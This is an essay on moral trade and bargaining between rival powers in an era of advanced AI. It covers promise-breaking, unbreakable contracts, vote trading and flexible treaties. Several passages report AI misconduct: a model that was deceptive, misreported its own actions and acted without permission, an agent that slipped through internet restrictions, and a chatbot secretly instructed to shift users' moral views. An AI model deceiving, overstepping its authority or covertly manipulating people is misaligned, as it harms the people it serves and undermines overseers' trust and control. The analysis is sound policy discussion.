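Some parties would break a deal because they thought it was right to do so. Suppose a utilitarian power promises to leave a tenth of its galaxies wild in return for another group's help in surviving a dangerous period. Once the danger has passed, the other group can't take back its help. The utilitarians believe each wild galaxy could instead hold trillions of happy people, so keeping the promise looks to them like a terrible mistake. As Ord warned, under most forms of consequentialism, they should break it unless enforcement or concern for their reputation gave them enough reason to keep it.

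The usual reply is that breaking a promise nearly always damages one's reputation. A consequentialist who expects to make many more deals should keep this one, because future partners will look at the record. But a reputation is only as useful as the deals it makes possible. A power with a decisive lead may not need any more partners, so it may have the least reason to protect its reputation when a betrayal would do the most damage.

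Another reply is that consequentialists should follow rules. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and those rules would surely include keeping promises. A consequentialist might also decide to become the kind of agent that never breaks its word, since others will offer such an agent better deals. Neither approach works unless the agent keeps its word even when breaking it would be very tempting. A leader who believes that whole galaxies are at stake will find it easy to argue that the best rule has an exception for such cases.

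People who strictly refuse to break promises make good trading partners, so a consequentialist would have a good reason to pretend to be that strict. Even sincere rule-keepers often excuse breaking promises made under duress, and a weaker power can nearly always claim that it signed under duress. And the leaders who made the promise may have successors who are less scrupulous.

An AI delegate might keep a deal more reliably than a human leader when power shifts, if its owner could give it a fixed commitment to keeping promises and let the other side examine the delegate. Both powers could then see in advance how it would act when betrayal became profitable. This would need much better methods for reading an AI system's goals than exist now. It would also work only if the owner could not replace the delegate later.

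### Contracts that nobody can break

In its 2025 essay, Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so the parties would not need to trust each other. If so, the rising power in the table could bind itself to 0.30 before it grew stronger, and the declining power would have no reason to attack.

The powers could jointly build an AI enforcer that could punish whichever of them broke the contract. To make the rising power prefer 0.30 to a war, the enforcer would have to reduce that power's chance of winning from 70 percent to below 37.5 percent, since 0.375 × 0.8 is 0.30. The enforcer would therefore have to be strong enough to change who would probably win, though not stronger than both powers combined. A weaker one might still prevent minor breaches.

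Alternatively, each power could hand its military and industry to AI systems designed to carry out the contract, and give up the ability to redesign them. This needs no separate army. But each power would have to be certain that the other had handed over everything, because one hidden data centre might be enough to build a system that could defeat the rest.

Both methods require the same kind of trust as a jointly built AI inspector, but an enforcer that went wrong could do more harm than an inspector's false report, because it could start a war or seize power for itself. If two powers could examine a system well enough to rule this out, they would have solved a large part of the problem of controlling advanced AI.

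Until the system worked, they would also have to rely on promises that no one could enforce, at a time when their relative power might be changing faster than ever. The side with the better researchers would probably do more of the work, which would give it more chances to tamper with the result, and it might decide halfway through that it no longer needed a contract. The sides would also have to agree on what to enforce. If they could not agree even on a ban on threats, as Forethought fears, a contract covering everything they cared about would be even harder to negotiate.

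The terms might turn out to be mistaken. Suppose the contract forbids either side from creating digital minds that suffer, but its definition of suffering leaves out half of the minds that do suffer. If the parties can amend the contract only by agreement, whichever side benefits from the error can refuse. If the enforcer can correct the terms as it sees fit, the parties have given it the power to make law. An expiry date would limit the damage, but the stronger side could wait until that date and demand better terms. A contract that nobody can break is even riskier if it binds people whose values later change.

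An unbreakable Missouri Compromise would have kept slavery out of Kansas. But if it had also guaranteed slavery in Missouri, no later majority could have abolished it there. Unbreakable contracts are probably best used for a few narrow promises, such as not attacking each other and not destroying what the other side values most. The parties could leave the rest to agreements they can revise, and accept that some of those will fail.

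### Delegates and promises in 2026

AI systems are still far from reliable enough for this. On September 28, 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

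Both faults would be serious in an AI delegate. If a delegate misreports its own actions, its side may break a deal without knowing it, and its leaders will then give false assurances in good faith. If it goes beyond its instructions, it may make promises that nobody authorised, and the other side would then have to decide whether to hold the group to them.

Making a delegate more cautious also has a drawback. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A negotiator that asked for permission at every step would lose much of the advantage of using AI to search through millions of possible deals. A more persistent one might treat its own side's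 limits as obstacles to get around.

The week before, according to Mint, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. The breach was small, but an AI inspector at a military site would depend on the same kind of restrictions.

These reports don't show that AI delegates will always be unreliable. OpenAI found the faults in testing before the public release and gave up a launch planned for the following days or weeks. But a power that built a slightly deceptive delegate might be less willing to hold it back if the deception favoured its own side.

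The companies' own promises have also changed as competition between them has changed. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its document on managing the risks of its models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This didn't break a deal, because Anthropic had made the pledge on its own and announced the change openly. There is a reasonable case for the new rule, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But if two closely matched companies both followed the rule, neither would pause.

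A joint promise could in principle solve this, and six companies made one on September 29 by signing the White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, including controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry, so a company that keeps it may lose ground to one that never signed.

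CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. By that later date, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance. These committees are the part of the accord meant to make companies fix the problems their auditors find, but their deadline has the weakest wording, and each committee belongs to the company it oversees.

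Dates still make the accord easier to keep, because everyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. The government also has other powers over the companies. Baker Botts notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. A company that broke a public promise about safety might therefore have to defend itself under laws outside the accord. Two rival governments that signed a similar accord would have no regulator above them.

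## Harm to people and values outside the deal

Two groups can agree on fair terms, keep every promise and still leave outsiders worse off. They judge a moral trade by their own values, and Ord accepts that it isn't guaranteed to be an improvement by anyone else's. Ordinary trade has the same weakness, since a factory and its customers can both gain while its smoke makes the neighbours ill. A moral trade can also hurt outsiders by damaging something they value, such as a forest they consider sacred, even if their own land and money are unaffected.

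A series of such deals can even harm the groups that make them. Suppose that any two of three groups can make a deal that each partner values at +1 and the third group values at −3, by their own moral views. If all three pairs make their deals, each group gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1.

| Deals so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| A with B, A with C | +2 | −2 | −2 |
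| All three pairs | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each deal is a Pareto improvement for the two groups that make it, but all three groups end up at −1. Each group does worse by its own standard, so this result doesn't depend on comparing scores between groups.

No group can protect itself by staying out. If A refuses to trade while B and C go ahead, A ends up at −3, worse than if it had joined in. All three could stay at zero by promising not to make deals in pairs, but any two of them could then gain by breaking the promise.

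### Vote trading

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that legislators can get into this position by trading votes. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, go through their example, in which three legislators, here called Ana, Ben and Cara, vote on six bills. The table shows what each bill is worth to each legislator if it passes. A bill that fails is worth nothing.

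| Bill | Ana | Ben | Cara | Pair that trades to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | −4 | Ben and Cara |
| Y | 3 | −4 | 2 | Ben and Cara |
| W | 2 | −4 | 3 | Ana and Ben |
| Z | −4 | 2 | 3 | Ana and Ben |
| T | −4 | 3 | 2 | Ana and Cara |
| V | 2 | 3 | −4 | Ana and Cara |

Without trades, every bill passes two to one, and each legislator's total is 2. But Ben strongly opposes Y, and Cara strongly opposes X. Ben agrees to vote against X if Cara votes against Y, and both bills fail. Each of them loses a bill worth 2 but avoids one worth −4, so each gains 2. Ana wanted both bills, so she loses 6. After the other pairs make similar deals, all six bills fail and everyone's total is 0. The gains and losses are twice those in the three groups' deals.

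Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trades are probably good for society, but that systematic trading can leave everybody worse off. The example supports only the second claim. If we add up the scores, Ana loses more from even the first deal than Ben and Cara gain together. Occasional trades help society only if outsiders usually lose less than the traders gain.

One remedy is to let all three bargain together. After the last deal, they could agree to undo everything and return to 2 each. Casella and Macé describe a later proof that when groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result, meaning that no further trade would benefit everyone taking part in it. Other sequences may repeat without ever settling, and a stable result can still be terrible for someone. Suppose that after their first deal, Ben and Cara also trade votes to defeat W and V. Only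 Z and T then pass, so Ben and Cara get 5 each and Ana gets −8, her lowest possible total. No trade between Ana and either of them would benefit both sides. Two allied powers could leave a third in the same position.

Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help. In one demanding model, farsighted traders may be unable to reach a stable result. People in a laboratory experiment behaved more simply, tending to collect votes on the issues they cared about most, perhaps as a precaution. More than two thirds of the vote allocations at which they stopped trading were stable, but many of their trades changed no outcome. *The Paradox of Vote Trading: Effects of Decision Rules and Voting Strategies on Externalities*, a follow-up to Riker and Brams's article, found that the paradox can arise even when everyone has a veto over each bill.

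A package that includes everyone can work much better. Suppose five groups each have a project worth 10 to themselves and −1 to each of the others. If they vote on the projects separately, each project fails four to one. If they approve all five together, each group gains 10 and loses 4. But in experiments, people who voted on similar projects one at a time approved the early ones more often than the later ones, and those whose projects came first preferred to keep the votes separate.

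Casella and Macé conclude that neither exchanging votes nor selling them reliably improves on ordinary majority voting. They see more promise in schemes that let each voter move votes from issues they care little about to issues they care about a lot, without trading with anyone.

Vote trading is a hard case for moral trade because a vote gives the voter some power over other people. Victoria and Paul trade only their own money and meals, so their deal needn't impose anything on a third person. Deals between rival powers will often be closer to Ben and Cara's, because two large powers acting together can decide things for everyone.

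### Ord's replies

Ord gives two reasons to think that moral trade will seldom do more harm than good. First, outsiders often benefit too. Anyone who cares about animals or poverty, for example, can welcome Victoria and Paul's deal. Second, if enough people of all views take part, he thinks the harm to outsiders is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

The point about outsiders is convincing for causes like poverty relief, which have many supporters and few opponents, but it is weaker when two groups divide something that a third also wants.

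Wide participation is not enough by itself, since all three groups in the first example took part equally and they all lost. Suppose there are *n* groups and every pair makes one deal, which gives each partner *g* and costs each outsider *h*. Each group is a partner in *n* − 1 deals and an outsider to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 others, so everyone gains overall only if

(*n* − 2)*h* < 2*g*

The total harm to outsiders has to be smaller than the partners' combined gain. If *g* is 1, each of three groups can bear a harm of just under 2 from each deal it is left out of. With 102 groups, a harm of 0.02 to each outsider is enough to cancel the gains. A practice that a hundred groups find slightly offensive can therefore cause as much total harm as one that a single group finds appalling.

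Participation helps more if outsiders can offer the parties something to drop a deal. C loses 3 when A and B trade, so it might give up 2.5 to provide each of them with something they value at 1.25. All three would prefer this to the trade. But C is still worse off than if A and B had never proposed the trade, and A and B now have a reason to propose other deals that C hates. Ord's prediction seems most plausible for agreements that include everyone they seriously affect, and those become harder to negotiate as the number of groups grows.

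Ord also considers that there may be an objectively correct morality, which perhaps nobody holds. Trades could then please everyone and still make the world worse. He thinks this is unlikely because our moral views probably cluster near the correct one, so changes that are improvements by our views are more likely to make the world better than worse. If our views pointed systematically in the wrong direction, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so it would be hard to blame trade in particular.

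That last point is about blame, and it doesn't make trade less harmful if our views are badly wrong. The claim about clustering also doesn't rule out a blind spot that most views share. Traders look for things they can easily give up, and the easiest are those that neither side values. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. During that time people became much better at getting what they wanted, including cheap meat. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, those people could have had largely decent values and still made the world much worse for chickens.

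Moral views may also be similar only while nobody can fully act on them, as Forethought argues about present moral agreement. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Ord's argument is therefore more reassuring about one person changing their diet in return for another's donation than about dividing galaxies among groups that can redesign life.

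### Those who cannot bargain

Animals, future people and possibly some AI systems have a stake in many deals they can't negotiate. Paul's vegetarianism spares animals only because Victoria is willing to pay for it, and which animals she protects depends on what she cares about. Tomasik's settlement between ecologists and welfarists would have left 40 percent of the suffering wild animals as they were, because the ecologists wanted to keep them.

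Many human groups have won better treatment by speaking up for themselves through protests, strikes and political movements. Forethought points out that the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do this. People who don't exist yet can't complain that nobody created them, though on many moral views creating them would be good if their lives were happy enough. An AI system might be able to talk but still be unable to speak for itself, because its developers could design it never to complain and even to enjoy its servitude, which might still be bad. If negotiators asked such a system what it wanted, they would get the answer its developers had built in.

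If good treatment uses up only a small share of the majority's resources, a minority who care about these beings can buy them protection with a modest part of its own, as in the optimistic example of the Roman coins. Suppose the minority owns 5 percent of all resources, and the majority uses the other 95 percent to run digital minds. If good treatment uses up 1 percent of the majority's resources, the minority can fully compensate the majority with 0.95 percent of the total, about a fifth of what it owns. If good treatment uses up 10 percent, full compensation takes 9.5 percent of the total, so the minority could protect only about half of the minds even if it spent everything it had.

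These figures assume that the majority charges no more than its costs and makes no threats, and that everyone in the minority pays their share. Even then, the protection lasts only as long as the minority keeps paying, so the minds could lose it if their protectors became poorer or moved on to another cause.

A person doesn't normally have to pay a neighbour not to beat his children, because beating them is illegal. The minority could use its bargaining power to get a similar law for digital minds, or to appoint guardians who could veto deals on the minds' behalf. This might cost more at first than paying for good treatment year by year, but the minds' safety would no longer depend on annual donations. The guardians would still have to work out what was good for minds very different from their own.

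### The prude and the lewd reader

It is disputed whether the parties to a deal should always be free to trade away their own legal protections. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of social choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a little personal liberty if people's preferences are unrestricted. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells Sen's example of a prude and a lewd reader with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

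| Ranking | Prude | Lewd reader |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Worst | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude doesn't want to read the book but would be even more distressed if the lewd reader enjoyed it. The lewd reader would like to read it but would enjoy the prude's shock even more.

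If people may decide for themselves what to read, it is better for the lewd reader to read the book than for nobody to, because he wants to read it. It is also better for nobody to read it than for the prude to, because the prude does not want to. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader did. The ranking is therefore circular, and every outcome has another ranked above it. Sen concluded that society should sometimes reject a change everyone prefers, if the preferences behind it are illiberal.

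The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that the two could make a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd reader does not. If the prude objects to the book on moral grounds and the lewd reader only wants amusement, this is a mixed moral trade. On Gibbard's view, the right to choose your own reading includes the right to bargain it away. Chang defends this view and cites Russell Hardin's remark that the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights. Some critics had already rejected Sen's definition of liberalism. In an early reply, Sen observed that they did not question his proof, and that he had claimed only to describe a value many people would accept.

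Sen was not persuaded by the contract solution either, and in later writings he argued that both readers would be tempted to cheat. The prude could turn the pages without reading them, and the lewd reader could find another copy. To enforce the contract, someone would have to watch what they read in private, which would threaten liberty more than the book does. A blog discussion, *Lewd and Prude* (2009), adds that such a contract relies on the state to enforce it, so the state has to judge which agreements deserve legal support.

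Sen also distinguished preferring an outcome from being willing to bargain for it. The prude may want the lewd reader not to read the book and still think that other people's reading is none of his business. A person with liberal values might therefore never offer the contract, or might refuse it.

Gibbard can reply that nobody has to sign. That is a good answer if the two readers decide for themselves, but less so if AI delegates negotiate for them, because a delegate that knew their preferences but not their scruples might sign at once. So a delegate should find out which of the other side's choices its user is willing to bargain over, as well as which outcomes the user prefers.

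Chang separates people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about how others live, and quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with someone only to prevent harm to others. Victoria wants to change what Paul eats, but her reason is that his meals harm animals. The prude cannot name a comparable victim of the lewd reader's book. Rival groups will often disagree about whether a practice has a victim, as Paul and Victoria would if she asked for a law against meat.

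A contract that is harmless by itself can also do harm if contracts like it become common. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, looks for rules based only on people's welfare for when a state may override voluntary agreements. For example, a poor community might sell its right to practise its religion in public and be glad of the money. But if such sales became common, powerful neighbours might refuse to do business with any community that wouldn't sell. Communities unwilling to sell at any price would then be worse off, so a ban on such sales could protect them.

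### Deals for peace that should be refused

Some deals may be wrong even if they bring peace and every party accepts them. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit strongly favours compromise and thinks people should often accept a peace that isn't fully just. But he thinks nobody should make what he calls a rotten compromise, whatever they would gain. This is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one whose cruelty and humiliation deny people their humanity. One of his examples is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

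This limit is needed because two powers could end a war by agreeing to enslave a third people, and both might consider the peace worth it. Neither would count the harm to the third people, who would have no say in the deal, just as enslaved Americans had no say in the Missouri Compromise.

An absolute ban on such deals is hard to accept if refusing one would lead to a war that killed millions and freed nobody. But a group can often make peace with a cruel regime without helping to run it. The US Constitution left slavery alone in the South, but it also required free states to return people who had escaped. A group today might promise not to attack a rival that mistreats digital minds, but refuse to return any that escape. The rival might then reject the deal, but if the group agreed to return them, it would be taking part in the mistreatment.

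Margalit's definition is about cruelty to human beings, and some groups will want to extend it. If vegetarians treated factory farming as an inhuman regime, they might have to refuse any peace that left it in place. If every group refused deals that allowed whatever it found most appalling, few deals would be possible. Rival powers could each publish a short list of things they would never agree to, so that negotiators knew which offers to leave out. But each side would be tempted to lengthen its list, because it wouldn't have to make concessions to prevent anything on it.

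## Trading while values are still changing

A group's list of terms it will never accept reflects only what it believes now. In fifty years, the group may have dropped half of those terms and added others that nobody had thought of. Its other values can change just as much, so rival powers that sign a deal are dividing up the world before either knows what it will eventually want.

Moral trade has some advantages while values are still changing. The parties don't have to settle what is good before they stop fighting. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, for example, could share out the wild animals without either side conceding the argument. Each side also gains from the other's survival if the other keeps providing something valuable. And a deal gives both sides time to think. A group that thinks it has a one in five chance of coming to value wild galaxies has a reason to leave some of them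 wild, even if it would currently prefer to fill them with people.

### Whether more thinking would bring agreement

In their 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that moral reflection will lead rival groups to agree. If it did, the groups would need a truce only until they had finished reflecting. The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Most people may still be within the first 10 metres. Advanced technology would take their reflection further, because people could redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers that companies had trained in different ways.

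Good advisers would correct factual mistakes and plain errors of logic, which would resolve some disagreements. But people would still have to choose how to reflect. One person may trust gut reactions to particular cases, while another prefers a simple theory that overrides them. They may also differ in how far they are willing to move from their present views. Forethought sees no reason why people with different starting points would make all these choices the same way, unless a moral truth guides them. MacAskill sounds less certain in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thinks that large numbers of people might converge, but also that all eight billion might end up with different views.

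Many people may not want to reflect on their values at all. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade them to spend the money on strangers.

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for planning for lasting disagreement from the start. It borrows a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander. According to "mistake theory", people disagree because somebody has made an error, so better information and reasoning should bring them together. According to "conflict theory", they disagree because their interests and values differ. The paper favours conflict theory for deep moral disputes, and cites research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to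 think. That research covers only people with ordinary brains and lifespans, and nobody has evidence about what a million years of assisted thought would do.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's picture, two groups whose values change are like walkers who each travel 100 miles and end up far from each other and from where they began. How far each group has moved from its starting point matters more for a treaty, because even if the groups never agree, the people who live under the deal may have little in common with the people who signed it.

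### Plans for the meantime

MacAskill would aim for viatopia, an intermediate state he compares to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before choosing a route. He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks the destination now, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time and gives little help when many huge problems arrive together. His list for Forethought includes keeping many futures possible and making society stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These aims can conflict, because safeguards against a tyrant may also make the arrangement's mistakes harder to correct.

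In the interview he welcomes a comparison with the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, where delegates debated for nearly four months and agreed mostly on procedures. 80,000 Hours quotes him describing this as "locking in a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". Much of the Constitution fits that description, but its clause on returning people who had escaped slavery does not. When rivals need each other's signatures, the procedures they write will usually include some of their bargains.

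Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worries that competition changes the people who compete. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he points out that it rewards whichever people and ideologies can win a fight, whether or not anybody would endorse them after careful thought. Rivals could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth can also give one side an advantage. He suggests they instead let AI systems earn money and defend them while the humans deliberate at their own pace. Once the humans know what they want, they can tell the systems how to use the resources gained.

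This plan needs AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend. It also needs some trade, because one rival may win the competition before deliberation has made them ready to agree. Christiano observes that both would have preferred to promise each other respect early on, before either knew who would win. Using the earlier bargaining figures, suppose each power is equally likely to end up with the default of 0.6 or the default of 0.1. If they wait and then split the surplus evenly, one gets 0.75 and the other 0.25. An early promise to share equally would give each of them 0.5 for certain. Any power with diminishing returns prefers that, and one with a linear view does equally well on average either way. The winner would still have to keep the promise after the shift in power.

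Competition can also be useful. Christiano worries that a community with terrible habits of reasoning, which would normally lose out to others, could keep its share forever if AI systems protected it. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* asks whether human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. Trade keeps a little competitive pressure, since a group that wants something from others has to offer them something they value.

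In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler proposes making fighting less attractive by making everyone much richer. He uses "Paretotopia" for a range of futures in which every party sees very large gains. In his example, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He argues that once people can expect AI to increase resources a thousandfold, a reasonable share will be nearly as good as having almost everything, and trying to seize the rest will be a foolish risk.

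Suppose two powers each hold half of all resources. Cooperation would increase the total, which they would split evenly. If one tries to seize more, it gets 90 percent if it succeeds and keeps only what it has now if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be before the attempt is worthwhile, on a linear view and on a logarithmic one, where every doubling of resources is worth the same.

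| Growth in total resources | Chance of success needed, logarithmic view | Chance of success needed, linear view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |

Drexler's argument works very well for the logarithmic power. It is much weaker for the linear one, which will still attack if it is moderately favoured to win. The result also depends on seeing all the growth at once. A thousandfold increase amounts to about 17 rounds of 50 percent growth, and a leader who considers only one round at a time is always in the top row. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later article with the same title as the talk, states explicitly that the decision has to be a single choice about a transformed future. Drexler therefore wants people to draft agreements through unofficial diplomacy, so that governments have them ready when the growth becomes obvious.

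The later article also acknowledges that greater wealth does less to satisfy people who want status, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. It claims that purely defensive systems could still keep unequal powers secure, but defers the argument. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill offers some real-world support for the wider idea, suggesting that rebellions are rare in rich democracies because people there have a lot to lose.

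Leibo and colleagues rely on institutions. They compare researchers who look for the true values to astronomers, and would rather be tailors, who stitch together whatever cloth they have. People who don't share values can still obey a ruling they dislike, because they accept the court's authority, expect the police to enforce it, profit from the system or simply obey out of habit. Leibo and colleagues want many overlapping centres of authority, so that no group or AI system becomes strong enough to dominate the rest.

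The plans differ most over the purpose of waiting. MacAskill and Christiano hope people will use the time to work out what they want, so they would leave large decisions until later. Leibo and colleagues don't expect a final answer and would keep adjusting the rules indefinitely. Drexler says little about changing values and concentrates on making peace more beneficial than conflict. Two rival powers could use parts of all these plans, but the institutions are the hardest part to supply, because the courts and legislatures in Leibo and colleagues' quilt mostly exist inside states.

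### What a permanent deal costs

A deal strong enough to bind a treacherous rival also binds an honest successor who has changed their mind. Suppose a permanent deal is worth 10 to a group if its values stay the same. If its values change, the deal is worth −40, because later members will be stuck with terms they consider terrible. If *p* is the chance of a change, the deal is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

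which is positive only if *p* is below 0.2. The group could instead sign a lease that it can end at any time. The lease is worth only 6 if values hold, since neither side will build anything lasting on terms that might end soon. If the group's values change, it walks away with 0. The lease is therefore worth 6(1 − *p*), which is more than the permanent deal once *p* exceeds 1/11.

| Chance that values change | Permanent deal | Lease |
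|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 9.1% (1/11) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 40% | −10 | 3.6 |

These chances add up quickly. If a group's values have a 1 percent chance of changing each year, the chance that they have changed at least once passes 1/11 in the tenth year and 20 percent in the 23rd. Ord and MacAskill's long reflection might last tens of thousands of years.

The −40 depends on the group caring what its later members will think, and some groups won't. Forethought suspects that many people would regard their own ideal, fully reflective self as an alien creature. A church that expects its members' grandchildren to lose their faith may want a permanent deal because it will bind those grandchildren. So the groups most eager for permanent terms may be those that have stopped reflecting, or that want to stop their descendants from reflecting.

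A lease also does badly when its end could start a war. If the example covers a promise not to attack, and the group would lose 20 if that promise ended, the lease is worth 6 − 26*p*. The lease is now better than the permanent deal only if *p* is above 1/6, and worse than nothing if *p* is above about 0.23. These figures favour keeping permanent terms for narrow promises such as non-aggression.

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 shows what can happen when a settlement ignores changing beliefs. It let each prince in the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. It did not protect Calvinists, whose faith then spread to several important states. It did anticipate that Catholic bishops who ruled territories might become Protestants, and required any who did to give up their office and lands. The Archbishop of Cologne converted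 in the 1580s and tried to keep both, but lost them in a war that lasted about five years. A much larger war began in 1618, and religion was one of its several causes.

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended that war in 1648, handled belief more flexibly. It recognised Calvinism and generally fixed ownership of church property as it stood in 1624, so a ruler who converted could no longer take over his subjects' churches for his new faith. On religious questions, Catholic and Protestant members of the imperial assembly met separately and had to reach agreement, so the majority could not outvote the minority. However, the peace protected only three churches and excluded smaller groups such as the Anabaptists.

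### Ways to leave room for second thoughts

Rival powers could write similar flexibility into a moral trade. The table compares four arrangements, each of which makes some promises harder to believe.

| Arrangement | What happens if values change | Cost in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The group takes back its resources when the term ends | Each side is tempted to cheat as the end approaches, and avoids long investments |
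| Review date | The parties can change the terms on a date they know in advance | Each side may build up its power before the review |
| Reserved resources | The group can put its new values into practice with what nobody has used yet | Everyone has to trust everyone else not to seize the reserve |
| Renegotiation | The parties can change the terms whenever they need to | A side may pretend that its values have changed to get better terms |

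A lease works only for things the borrower can give back. If one group borrows a wild galaxy and fills it with cities, the lender will never recover the wilderness. To prevent this, the lease would have to limit what the borrower may do, which makes the lease even less valuable.

Review dates are less dangerous if each subject has its own. A power that was briefly ahead in AI could then reopen only the terms due for review, such as those on forests, and not those on territory or digital minds. But negotiators would find it harder to trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

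Keeping some resources in reserve lets groups divide them later without undoing what someone has already built. Two powers might divide a tenth of the reachable galaxies now and leave the rest until they have had more time to think. A patient group loses little by waiting, but a group that discounts the future loses a lot. The main danger is theft of the reserve. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize unowned resources in space and make its superiority permanent. An unguarded reserve therefore encourages a race to claim it, and the guards would need to be strong enough to stop whoever was ahead.

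Renegotiation by mutual consent protects each side from false claims, but it also lets whichever side gains from a mistake refuse to correct it. An exit fee could help. Suppose the permanent deal lets either party leave by paying the other 8, and the prospect of compensation persuades both to offer full terms. The deal is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, which is more than the lease as long as *p* is below one third. A group that really faces a loss of 40 will pay 8 to escape, while one that is pretending will pay only if it expects more than 8 from a new deal. Two great powers would struggle to collect the fee from each other, for the same reasons that make large deposits between them impractical.

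### How trading affects what people come to believe

Suppose Paul begins to suspect that animals matter. If he tells Victoria, she may stop donating, because he would avoid meat anyway. He can keep her donations by hiding his doubts or by not looking into the question. The pressure to do either could be stronger in a large movement, whose leaders might depend on income that continues only while the members hold a certain view. Forethought suggests that people may avoid learning moral truths that would motivate them to act against their own interests, and a moral trade can create such an interest.

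Victoria could reduce the pressure by promising to pay Paul for five years no matter what he comes to believe. He could then think about animals without losing money, and the promise would cost her nothing extra if he would otherwise have hidden his change of mind. Rival powers could do the same by tying each concession to the views the parties held when they signed. But each party would again have a reason to look stubborn when the deal came up for renewal.

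AI delegates might help by revealing what each side really cares about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents make "value-based commitments", in which an agent tells a partner what outcomes it cares about and what norms it will follow in unexpected situations. The paper leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. Even honest disclosure might do harm if it made a group reluctant to revise the values it had announced.

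Trade can also draw groups towards each other's views without their thinking much about it. According to Forethought, people with very unusual morals find it harder to trade, which gives them a reason to conform outwardly, and outward conformity often changes beliefs. It offers this as one possible explanation for the spread of liberal values as the world economy became more connected. A thousand years of trade could thus produce a broad moral agreement that might keep the peace but would be weak evidence of what anyone would believe after free reflection.

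Some of the pressure could come through the negotiators themselves. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach and talked with people for five minutes about an immoral event. The chatbot knew how each person had rated the event from 1 to 9, and had secret instructions to move most ratings in a chosen direction. The paper reports lasting effects. Judging one event differently is a much smaller change than giving up a religion, and people might resist an AI system that they knew belonged to a rival. But a group's own delegate would talk to its members every day, and it might learn to make them want less if that helped it close more deals.

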